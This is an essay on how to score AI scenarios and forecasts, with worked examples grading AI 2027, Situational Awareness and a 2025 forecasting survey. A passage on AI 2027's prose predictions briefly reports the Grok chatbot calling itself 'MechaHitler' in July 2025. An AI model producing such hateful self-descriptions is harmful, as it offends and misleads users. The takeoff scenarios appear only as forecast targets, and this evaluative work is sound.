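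People often have strong opinions about AI risk, so Mandel's criticism matters more here than it did for reports on foreign politics. One group of readers should say what the text implies, and a different group should give their own forecasts. The first group should include believers, sceptics and, as Lehner and colleagues recommend, some people who know little about the subject. This group should interpret the text soon after publication, before anyone knows which parts came true.

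Keeping the raters blind would be difficult with a famous scenario. An AI expert asked whether China stole the leading American model in 2027 will probably recognise the plot. Mixing in made-up claims and claims from rival scenarios would help keep the raters from telling which answers favour which author. Raters from outside the field are less likely to recognise the scenario, but may find it harder to judge technical claims.

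A single scenario also has too few claims for the calibration measure that Lehner and colleagues trusted most. If 50 claims are spread evenly over five probability levels, each level has ten, and chance alone will typically move the share that comes true by 13 to 16 percentage points at the middle levels. A perfectly calibrated author could easily look as bad as the worst documents in the 2012 study.

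A better approach is to give readers several rival texts and the same list of precisely worded questions, and have them infer probabilities from each text. Lehner and colleagues note that error scores and discrimination then become meaningful, because no author has chosen the questions. A text would sometimes not address a question, so the comparison would have to use only the questions that all the texts address.

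Living authors can make much of this work unnecessary by recording a probability for each main claim in an appendix, as the Canadian analysts did, without changing the prose. Lehner and Stastny also suggest using the method to test a draft on a few readers before publication. A writer who means 40% but learns that readers infer 80% can then change the sentence.

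## How do many answers add up to a verdict on the whole scenario?

Counting how many of a scenario's resolved claims came true can favour the wrong scenario. Suppose that automation is fast in scenario A, while companies adopt AI slowly in a rival scenario B. A grader takes four claims from A and asks supporters of both scenarios to give each claim a probability. Two of the claims come true.

| Claim | A | B | Did it happen? | Effect on the odds |
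|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI rises | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes | 1.3 to 1 for A |
| AI writes most of a leading company's code | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes | 1.3 to 1 for A |
| Office employment falls | 0.7 | 0.3 | No | 2.3 to 1 for B |
| Payroll tax receipts fall | 0.6 | 0.2 | No | 2 to 1 for B |

The four answers together favor B, even though half of A's predictions came true and A's supporters were more confident than B's about both of those. The probability of this exact set of answers is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.086 under A and 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.235 under B, which is 2.7 times as high. A reader who started out undecided between the two should now give A only a 27% chance. B also has the better Brier score, 0.095 compared with 0.225 for A. A does worse because its supporters were confident in the predictions about jobs and taxes, which failed, while B's supporters doubted them.

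The result also depends on the choice of rival. If the rival's probability had been 50% for every question, the outcomes would have been 1.4 times as probable under A as under the rival. A scenario's supporters can make it look good by comparing it with a view that nobody holds, so the grader should pick a rival that has supporters of its own.

### Claims that overlap

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, within each story, the answer to one claim doesn't change the odds of another. That is unlikely to hold for jobs and payroll taxes, because office workers who keep their jobs mostly go on paying tax. If the two claims are really one fact, multiplying both counts it twice, so only the jobs claim should be included. The probabilities are then 0.216 and 0.294, and B's advantage falls from 2.7 to 1.4.

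Claims usually overlap only partly. The grader can allow for this by asking each side how likely tax receipts are to fall if employment holds up. If A's supporters say 15% and B's say 5%, steady receipts add little evidence against A, and the overall ratio is 1.5 in B's favor. Dependence between claims can also make a second failure more damaging. Suppose A's supporters had argued that companies would cut pay if they didn't cut jobs, so receipts had a 90% chance of falling even with steady employment. If B's supporters still said 20%, the ratio would be about 11.

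Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend choosing early warning signs that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with each other. These aims partly conflict, because good signs of the same scenario tend to appear together. For example, a scenario might have a 50% chance of being right, with two signs that each have a 90% chance of appearing if it is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. The signs will then match 82% of the time, even if nothing else connects them. Double counting is a problem only when signs would still move together if everyone already knew whether the scenario was right, as jobs and taxes would.

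Overlap between questions doesn't bias an average Brier score, but it makes the average less reliable. If the scores on n questions have an average correlation of r, their average is about as reliable as one from n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. With 39 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that works out to about 4.5 independent questions. Takeoff stories are especially prone to overlap. In *AI 2027*, most of the later events depend on AI speeding up AI research, so one mistake about that speedup could produce dozens of wrong answers.

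### Who sets the weights?

In the example, the weights come from the probabilities, so a claim counts for more when the two sides disagree more about it. These weights suit a grader who wants to know which story is right. A minister who cares far more about unemployment than about who writes a company's code could reasonably want a score that gives jobs more weight. But that score would measure how useful the forecasts were to the minister, and shouldn't replace the likelihood ratio as evidence about the stories.

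Weights chosen after the event can reverse a result. A's Brier score becomes better than B's if the spending and coding claims together get more than 78% of the weight. Someone could easily argue that these claims were central to the automation story, so the grader needs to publish the weights before the answers are known.

### Partial credit

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, closes with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and its authors grade them a year later. Of the 69 predictions they made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial might be the right event at the wrong size, the right trend led by a different company, or a threshold that the world approached but did not cross. The overall record is 48% if partials earn nothing and 57% if they earn half a point, and other rules would give other results:

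| Rule for partials | All 69 predictions | Made in 2024 | Made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 48% | 50% | 20% |
| Left out | 59% | 63% | 40% |
| Half credit | 57% | 60% | 45% |
| Full credit | 67% | 70% | 70% |

The ten predictions from 2025 included two hits and five partials. They did as well as the previous year's predictions under the most generous scoring rule, but less than half as well under the strictest. The authors decide for themselves what counts as a partial. They advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion" and publish a reason for every verdict.

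It is better to split a claim into parts in advance than to give partial credit. One of the report's predictions concerned Apple and AI that runs on the user's own device, and the authors now say it had the right trend but the wrong company leading it. If the claim had been split, the trend would have been a hit and Apple's role a miss. Half credit for the combined claim gives the same total, but it hides the possibility that everyone expected the trend and only the part about Apple was informative. For a prediction about size, the grader can ask whether the result passed each of several thresholds.

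No rule for scoring partly correct predictions can make up for the lack of probabilities. The authors point out that most of their predictions are about unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. If a well-informed rival had given each prediction a 25% chance, the rival would have expected 17 hits, and 33 would be impressive. If the rival had given each a 60% chance, the expected number would have been 41, and 33 would fall short.

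Accuracy seems to vary by subject, but the evidence is thin. With half credit for partly correct predictions, the predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. If the difference is real, it matters for AI scenarios, which often combine technical progress with government reactions. However, the geopolitics figure comes from four predictions, so changing one verdict could move it by 25 points.

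### Is "right but late" an error?

In 2018, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model also missed its deadline but later came true. The report defends the strict deadline by arguing that a prediction that cannot be wrong about timing does not count as a forecast.

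They are right about the forecast, but a late event may still be evidence for the story behind it. How much depends on what the rivals expected. Suppose that three people spread their probabilities for some event over time:

| | By the end of 2027 | 2028–2029 | 2030–2032 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast story | 70% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Slow story | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 2% | 3% | 5% | 90% |

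If the event happens in 2028, that favours the fast story over the sceptic by 5 to 1, but the slow story over the fast one by 2 to 1. If it happens in 2031, the fast story does no better than the sceptic, even though the sceptic thought the event would probably never happen. The fast story's supporters were so sure it would happen early that they gave 2030–2032 the same 5% chance as the sceptic did.

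A single delay can also be counted many times. If a breakthrough arrives a year late and ten other events depend on it, a grader who checks each date will record 11 misses for what may be one error. It is better to record the delay once and then check whether the later events followed at the expected intervals. *AI 2027*'s graders did something similar when they expressed progress as a share of the pace in the story. Recording a delay once works only if the story's supporters say in advance how long a delay they would accept.

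### Combining questions into an index

Forecasting platforms have tried to combine many questions into a single number. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) explains how Metaculus does this. An index's author chooses questions that together indicate something too vague to forecast directly, gives each a weight, and decides whether a "yes" should move the index up or down. The index is the weighted average of the forecasts, on a scale from −100 to 100.

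The platform's first example was about readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. Workshop participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030, and each named three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before it did. They narrowed the list to eight, partly by looking for questions that didn't overlap, and each distributed ten points among them. A public list of AI safety incidents tied for first with legislation that would make companies follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be more open. Hickman says weights could come from a measure such as value of information, or could be completely "vibes-based".

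Experts can disagree even about whether a given answer counts for or against a scenario. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, asked 17 experts and policymakers about the future of relations between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley. Nearly half of those who expected relations to improve thought a stronger American technology sector would help, but none of the others did. Anyone building an index that included the sector's strength would have to choose between these views.

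### The Democracy Threat Index

A larger Metaculus index, the *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), has 39 questions on electoral integrity, political rights, civil liberties, the rule of law, checks and balances, and information. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, chose the indicators. Each question is about whether an event will happen within a two-year period, such as the Justice Department charging journalists under the Espionage Act or the president's net worth reaching four times its level before the election.

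The index is the average of the 39 probabilities, so every event has the same weight. A president telling law enforcement to ignore a court order counts the same as a senior officer entering an election campaign soon after leaving the military. An average also doesn't account for the possibility that one extreme event might be enough to end a democracy, or that several events together might be much worse than the sum of their separate effects.

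A commenter on the announcement accused Bright Line Watch of listing things that left-wing academics thought the Trump administration might do, and of omitting questions that would embarrass the Biden administration. One question was whether the Justice Department had overridden normal procedures to protect the president's family. The commenter disputed the "no" recorded for Biden's term, citing a plea deal offered to Biden's son. Metaculus agreed to reconsider the label "nonpartisan" but pointed out that Bright Line Watch had harshly criticised Biden too.

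Scott Alexander raises a related concern in Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. The bribery questions mention payments through a cryptocurrency, which so far is mainly a Republican form of corruption. Leaving out such payments would have favoured Republicans, but including them could mean that the question writers searched harder for Republican wrongdoing. Alexander is especially doubtful about the index's values for 2021 to 2024, which come from applying questions written in 2025 to earlier years. The writers may have avoided events that had already happened because they seemed dull. He trusts the forecasts for later years more, and expects the index to become more useful as the biases of 2025 become less relevant.

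Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 events the index tracked for 2025–2026 had happened by August 2026. Yet the political scientists it surveyed rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 in July, up from 57 in February and March and from a low of 53 in April 2025. These results are compatible, because an event that has happened stays in the count for the rest of the two years, whereas a rating can recover. But they give different impressions of whether democracy was eroding.

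Two of the 11 events had already happened, but most forecasters had missed them and put their probabilities at 7% and 13%. A former vice admiral had filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty, and the Department of Homeland Security had awarded a contract worth over $100 million to a company that gave $1 million to a political group linked to Trump. AI forecasting systems pointed out both. Without Metaculus's corrections, these two questions would have kept the index nearly five points too low. Metaculus also annulled a question about mergers because its criteria misdescribed how regulators work. It wrongly resolved another question, about military deployments, then annulled and relaunched it.

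An index can also fall simply because its questions' deadlines are closer. If an event has a 30% chance of happening within two years and the danger is constant, the chance drops to 16% if it hasn't happened after one year. Bright Line Watch found that forecasts for 2025–2026 had drifted down during 2026, but that most were fairly stable after adjusting for the shorter time left. An index of AI scenario questions with fixed deadlines needs the same adjustment.

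The index still has some use. Alexander notes that its expected value for 2027–2028 fell from 47% in late 2025 to 39%, and finds this plausible in hindsight. But people can't use a value of 39% to settle an argument about whether democracy is collapsing unless both sides have said what value they expect.

### From scenario to measurable trend

CSET's Foretell project started with whole scenarios. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three possible worlds in 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", the AI industry booms while tensions between the US and China rise. In "Virtually Integrated", the industry booms and tensions fall. In "Domestic & Securitized", the industry declines and tensions rise. The paper leaves out a world with a declining industry and falling tensions because experts considered it unlikely.

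For each scenario, they listed trends that would come before it and found statistics to represent each trend. Rising tension, for instance, would show up in trade between the two countries, visas for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. A computer projected each statistic from its past values, and Foretell's forecasters, mostly graduate students, predicted it too. The difference shows how far they expected the future to depart from the trend:

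Trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

The forecasters expected trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the projection's interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9. The division accounts for some statistics always fluctuating a lot. The other measures of tension had departures of 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average of all four is 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the airspace incursions a tenth would raise the average to 0.8.

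Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. They stopped short of calculating a number for each scenario because doing so would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of trends. Their published figures show that they were wise to stop:

| Trend (expected departure) | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
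|---|---|---|---|
| Tensions (0.6) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Military investment in AI (0.2) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Commercial investment in AI (0.2) | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Migration of skilled workers (−0.3) | 0.3 | −0.3 | Not used |
| Remote work in technology (5.2) | −5.2 | 5.2 | Not used |
| Plain average | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The ranking of scenarios depends on how the trends are combined, a technical choice that most readers would never notice. A plain average, in which positive numbers favour a scenario, would have made "Virtually Integrated" the clear winner, entirely because of a huge expected rise in remote jobs for software engineers. Counting how many trends point towards each scenario puts it last.

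The forecasters did fairly well on the individual statistics. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* covers the first 16 to resolve. The forecasters' average error was 0.34, compared with about 0.55 for the projections. They beat the projection on eight statistics, lost on three and roughly tied on five. The sample was small, and some questions stayed open into the period they covered, so a few forecasters may have seen some of the data.

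One of the forecasters' worst mistakes was expecting the Defense Department's spending on AI contracts and grants to exceed the projection. It came in below, although the forecast had counted in favour of both leading scenarios. The AI industry then boomed, which ruled out "Domestic & Securitized". Better forecasts of individual statistics are valuable, but they don't test whether CSET chose the right statistics to represent each scenario.

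### Should anyone score a planning scenario?

Many people who write scenarios for governments and companies would reject turning them into predictions that can be scored. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) traces their reasons back to planning for nuclear war. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, first tried to calculate the best strategy. Its model produced a plan to overwhelm Soviet air defences with ageing bombers that carried no bombs, with no regard for the pilots' lives. Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at RAND, turned to imagined futures as "ersatz experience" for a kind of war that nobody had fought.

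Planners in this tradition typically choose two major uncertainties, combine their extremes into four possible worlds, and work out how each might come about. They ask only that a scenario be plausible, because they believe nobody can put meaningful odds on such different futures. A good scenario challenges assumptions and helps an organisation adapt, whether or not it comes true.

Scoring hits would be unfair to a set of mutually exclusive scenarios. A RAND report described four possible Chinas by about 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding. At most one can happen, so even a perfect set would have a hit rate of 25%. It would be fairer to ask whether the real China fell within the range, and whether plans made with the scenarios worked better than plans made without them. Scoblic and Tetlock note that forecasters see no consistent evidence for the claimed benefits of scenario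 planning.

They also argue that planners eventually need probabilities. A government can't prepare equally for China's triumph and its collapse, so it has to know which is more likely. They propose attaching a varied cluster of short-term questions to each scenario, such as whether China's economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023. If the forecasts all move in one direction, the government can adjust its plans before the events happen. The questions have to be short-term because, they concede, even the best forecasters do little better than guessing three to five years ahead.

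Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, similarly argue that people can both improve short-term forecasts and plan for disaster. They were replying to Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events and had called research on superforecasters a "masquerade" because, he argued, skill at short-term questions reveals little about catastrophes. They say that planning for every imaginable threat would be too expensive, so planners must set priorities, and those depend on judgements of probability even if nobody states them. Scenario planners make such judgements too when they call one future plausible and leave another out.

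Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the benefit of better forecasting with rough figures based on forecasting tournaments. To catch half of the real threats, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 16% of the cases where there was no threat, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. To catch 84%, the false alarm rates would be 50% and 67%. Policymakers still have to decide how many false alarms they can accept, but better forecasts let them catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms. But the figures come from questions about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that nobody knows how far the advantage extends to much rarer events.

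Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, deny that the approaches complement each other. The chance that a loss exceeds some threshold is different from the loss to expect. If K is the threshold and P(x) is the chance of a loss greater than x, the expected loss from events above the threshold is:

K × P(K) + the integral of P(x) from K to infinity

A yes-or-no forecast covers only P(K), the probability that losses exceed K. The expected loss from such events is K × P(K) plus an integral that accounts for how far losses go beyond K. For disasters whose sizes follow a power law with exponent α above 1, the integral equals K × P(K) / (α − 1), and α is lower when extreme events are more common. With α at 3, the integral is half as large as K × P(K). With α at 1.1, it is ten times as large, so someone could forecast P(K) perfectly and still miss most of the expected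 loss. Taleb and colleagues put α for wars and pandemics below 1, which makes the expected loss infinite.

This objection is strong against a question like "Will an AI-enabled attack kill more than a million people?", because the answer doesn't distinguish one million deaths from a billion. Asking about several thresholds would help, although estimates for the highest would be very uncertain. The objection is weaker against a forecast of human extinction, because the question already specifies the size of the loss and the main uncertainty is the probability. It doesn't support the planners' position either, because Taleb and colleagues want decisions to rest on the whole distribution of possible losses, which requires more mathematics than a single probability.

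Planners and forecasters have since tried working together. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman of RAND and Metaculus propose breaking scenarios into forecasting questions and using the answers to revise the scenarios. That is sensible for planning, but a grader needs to keep the original version. Otherwise, revisions will gradually make the scenario match events, and nobody will be able to tell how accurate the original was.

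### Scoring the story and scoring its author

Scoring a story separately from its author resolves some of the argument over scoring. Suppose scenario A's author gives it only a 30% chance and thinks B will happen otherwise. Their probability for falling office employment is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, below the story's 0.7. Across all four claims, their Brier score is 0.113, which is half of the story's 0.225 and not much worse than B's 0.095. The author's forecasts were good, even though the outcomes count against the story and should lead the author to lower its probability from 30% to about 14%.

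A grader can score the story using the probabilities its claims would have if the story were right. To score the author, the grader needs the probabilities the author actually believed, which include the chance that the story is wrong. The two sets of probabilities differ considerably for *AI 2027*. Its authors said AI progress would probably be slower than in the story, so slower progress would be evidence against the story but would match what they expected.

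## How have published AI takeoff scenarios fared when graded?

Graders of *AI 2027* have variously concluded that events are a few weeks behind the story, moving at two-thirds of its speed, or several months ahead of it. The scenario came out on 3 April 2025. Its main dates, as AI Futures Project's *Our first project* gives them, are early 2027 for the complete automation of coding and late 2027 for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. (The AI Futures Project is the non-profit that produced the scenario.)

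*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the pace of AI progress with the scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote. They put the numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule.

### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo express progress as a multiplier, which is 1 if events keep to the story's schedule and 0.5 if they move half as fast. Once events reach a milestone, the simplest way to calculate it is:

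Pace = time the scenario allowed / time events took

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario was published. In the scenario, companies reach $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. Counting from early April, the predicted time was two to three months and the actual time was about six, so the pace was 0.33 to 0.5 times the predicted one. This measure is crude because a private company's valuation changes only when somebody buys its shares. A share sale in August would have improved the score even if AI progress had been the same.

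The revenue forecast was more accurate. The authors had predicted that the leading company would earn $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion. The least accurate benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase.

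The forecast for coding time horizons received two grades. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the authors' April 2025 forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error and showed a different curve. The first figure is a better test of the model, but the second is a fairer grade for the forecast as published, because readers in April 2025 saw the graph.

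Lifland and Kokotajlo largely estimated, rather than measured, how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most to a takeoff story. They rated it behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of that year was similar to what they had originally assumed for the start of the story. Outside evidence conflicted. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer when they could use AI tools, while Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI typically doubled their coding speed.

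The overall pace also depends on how the multipliers are combined. Across all 15 predictions, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. If those seven averaged 90%, for example, the other eight must have averaged 62%. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't think computing power deserved almost half the weight, because most of their uncertainty is about how much ability a given amount of it produces. They therefore averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Their reason is good, but it would be more convincing if they had published it with the scenario.

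The choice shifts the implied start of takeoff by almost a year. In the story, takeoff lasts throughout 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, which gives Lifland and Kokotajlo's range of late 2027 to mid-2029. At 58%, takeoff would begin in April 2028, and at 84% in May 2027. They also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusted their range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 to account for this.

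Some shortfall was predictable from how AI 2027 was written. In a discussion below *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), one of the scenario's writers said the process partly involved choosing what felt most likely at each point. Another commenter replied that a chain of most likely steps will usually run too fast, because a step can finish only a little early but can finish very late. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of taking three months, a 20% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking nine. If the writer picks the most likely duration for every step, the story lasts 30 months. The average outcome is 46 months, which means events would move at 65% of the story's pace.

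### How the authors graded their prose

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that had no number by quoting the story passage by passage and commenting on each. They had no fixed scale, so their verdicts are phrases like "fairly accurate" and "broadly accurate".

| What the story has in 2025 | The authors' comment |
|---|---|
| AI agents, advertised as personal assistants that can order a burrito, struggle to find users | Correct: OpenAI advertised its agent with a travel booking, and few people used it |
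| Coding agents take instructions through Slack or Teams | Right in spirit, though they doubted there was much use of those two programs |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead looked more like zero to two months |
| Developers train models to follow a written specification | True, but it was already true at publication |
| No more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | Unclear |

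The last row concerns Grok, the chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. A footnote to the scenario had excluded behaviour that users provoked, but Grok's was partly provoked and partly unprovoked. The footnote narrowed the dispute, but it also needed a rule for such mixed cases.

These comments are candid about misses, but they can't be turned into a score because the authors gave no probabilities and mixed easy predictions with hard ones. Vague wording also made the predictions harder to grade. In the story, developers update their models "frequently", and the authors cited the faster pace of releases in 2025. A commenter had understood the word to mean retraining every day or week, and gave the prediction a B or B-minus. The same commenter asked which company was supposed to have the lead of zero to two months, since different companies seemed to be ahead at different things.

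### Changing the list

In a note added in July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo used newer data to raise their estimate of the pace to about 75%. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the type of average.

The February and August results aren't directly comparable because the list of measures changed. Lifland and colleagues removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted, and also removed the compute predictions for late 2025. They skipped the largest Chinese company's computing budget because they had too little data, and they split the research speedup into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but judging the original forecast requires keeping them.

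Their biggest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, and perhaps they should have, but a replacement chosen in August 2026 could improve their score only on later predictions.

Lifland and colleagues thought the story's account of the automation of coding in early 2026 was very accurate, but its account of mid-2026 was less so. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes acquiring computing power a priority. They saw no sign of this. The story also has the leading American company secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by then, but they judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure even against current AI agents.

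### Why outside graders disagreed

*Checking in on AI-2027*, from October 2025, reaches a much kinder verdict on the mid-2025 predictions: they came true late, but "by weeks, not months". For SWE-bench, it uses a score of 82% that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved in late September. That score came from letting the model make several attempts at each problem and then selecting one. The story doesn't say whether such scores count. Commenters who accepted them still disagreed about the pace:

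| Who | What they compared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | 74.5% by mid-2025, against 85% | Surprisingly slow |
| *Checking in on AI-2027* | 82% in late September, against 85% in August | A few weeks late |
| A commenter | A gain of 12 points in six months, against 15 in five | 33% slower |
| The same commenter | The gain since May 2025 only | More than 60% slower |

The prediction about computer use had a similar problem. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks, but the benchmark's makers later released a corrected version. *Checking in on AI-2027* counts results on the corrected version, where Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in September and another system scored 70% in early October. A commenter estimated the best score on the original version at about 56%. It isn't obvious which version is easier, since one model's score rose from 28%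 to 36% on the corrected version and another's fell from 38% to 31%. Stating the benchmark version and the number of attempts allowed could have prevented both disputes.

"One month late" and "25% slower" can also describe the same result. The August predictions were made about four months ahead, and the events took about five months. If everything else slips in proportion, the developments set in January 2027 in the story would arrive around June. In the comments, the grader accepted this calculation but still thought a five-month delay was small.

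An independent tracker, run by a consultant in Hamburg who works on companies' use of AI, divides the scenario into 53 predictions. AI agents gather the evidence, and the consultant approves every change of status. In April 2026 the count was:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

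The tracker rated 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. That share falls to 26% if only confirmed predictions count, and rises to 87% if the untestable and "emerging" ones are left out. The result depends heavily on how "emerging" predictions are treated, though that status could describe almost any event with some early signs. In the tracker, predictions about security and government were also running ahead of those about ability, which may partly reflect how striking events get matched to the text.

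Forecasters at the company FutureSearch contributed to the scenario's original timelines forecast and were more sceptical than its authors. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of them writes that a story is hard to score because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they came. The post instead sets passages from the story beside recent news, such as the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, and calls the number of parallels unnerving. Yet the company's forecast for superhuman coders (AI systems that can match the best engineers at any coding task while being faster and cheaper) moved only from 2032 to 2031. That one-year change is probably a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the post's description of the parallels.

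### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", that companies would build trillion-dollar computing clusters, and that the US government would take charge of a national AI project by 2027 or 2028. Three graders have since assessed the essay using different methods.

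In June 2025, Nathan Delisle checked the arithmetic in Aschenbrenner's essay. Aschenbrenner expected computing power and better algorithms each to add about half an order of magnitude a year to effective compute, for a combined tenfold yearly increase. Delisle found this pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. That is a factor of about three, or six months of predicted progress, so a single new model is weak evidence about whether the trend is right.

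The second grader, in March 2026, had Anthropic's Claude check the essay's main claims and Google's Gemini criticise the results twice. The grader rated revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best available figure was $60 billion. A reader thought that missing by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, wasn't so bad. The grader agreed that the rating seemed harsh and softened the wording.

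A scorecard from June 2026, also produced with a lot of help from Claude, sorts the essay's claims into eight predictions. It rates three as on track (models' ability at knowledge work, growth in effective compute, and investment), one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Revenue isn't among the eight, but the grader describes it in the notes as well behind, comparing the $60 billion with reports from the spring that put OpenAI at about $25 billion and Anthropic at about $20 billion. The two graders agree that revenue fell short. They disagree on whether it was the essay's worst mistake, and on the size of the shortfall, because they count income from different sets of companies.

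The scorecard rates Aschenbrenner's prediction about open models, whose weights anyone can download, as the worst mistake. He expected them to fade as American companies kept their algorithms secret, but the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind the leading models and much cheaper. A commenter objected that this was still a large gap, and that investors evidently saw value in secrecy. The grader conceded that whether open models fade and whether secrecy gives a lasting advantage are separate questions, and that only the first was clearly settled.

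The scorecard handles this dispute well in one respect, by stating in advance what would change the verdict. The rating returns to "open" if the gap widens to more than about 18 months for two consecutive model generations. The scorecard also states that it interprets the essay as a careful reader would have in 2024.

*AI 2027* got a "basically right" for much the same gap. It predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind in mid-2026, and Lifland and colleagues cited an estimate of seven months. Aschenbrenner got a "wrong" because he had predicted something different. A gap of six or seven months is therefore evidence about which of the two scenarios better describes the competition with China, which neither grade shows by itself.

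### What forecasters did with precise questions

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the answers. Most respondents had worked in AI or studied it, usually for no more than five years, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were therefore sympathetic to takeoff scenarios, but they answered questions with set deadlines and sources.

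| By the end of 2025 | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
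| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, and the largest error was an underestimate. Forecasters predicted too high a score on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench, and *AI 2027* made the same mistake a few months later. This suggests a problem with the benchmark more than with takeoff scenarios. All the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a model would have had to solve nearly all of those to score 85%, and others besides to score 88%.

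Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey's starting figure was out of date, which explains only part of the error. From the true starting point of about $6.4 billion, even respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only about $19 billion. *AI 2027* came much closer with its figure for a single company, although it drew on a few more months of information.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and all three levels rose. OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer. The average Brier score on the other three was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three related questions are too few to show a lack of skill.

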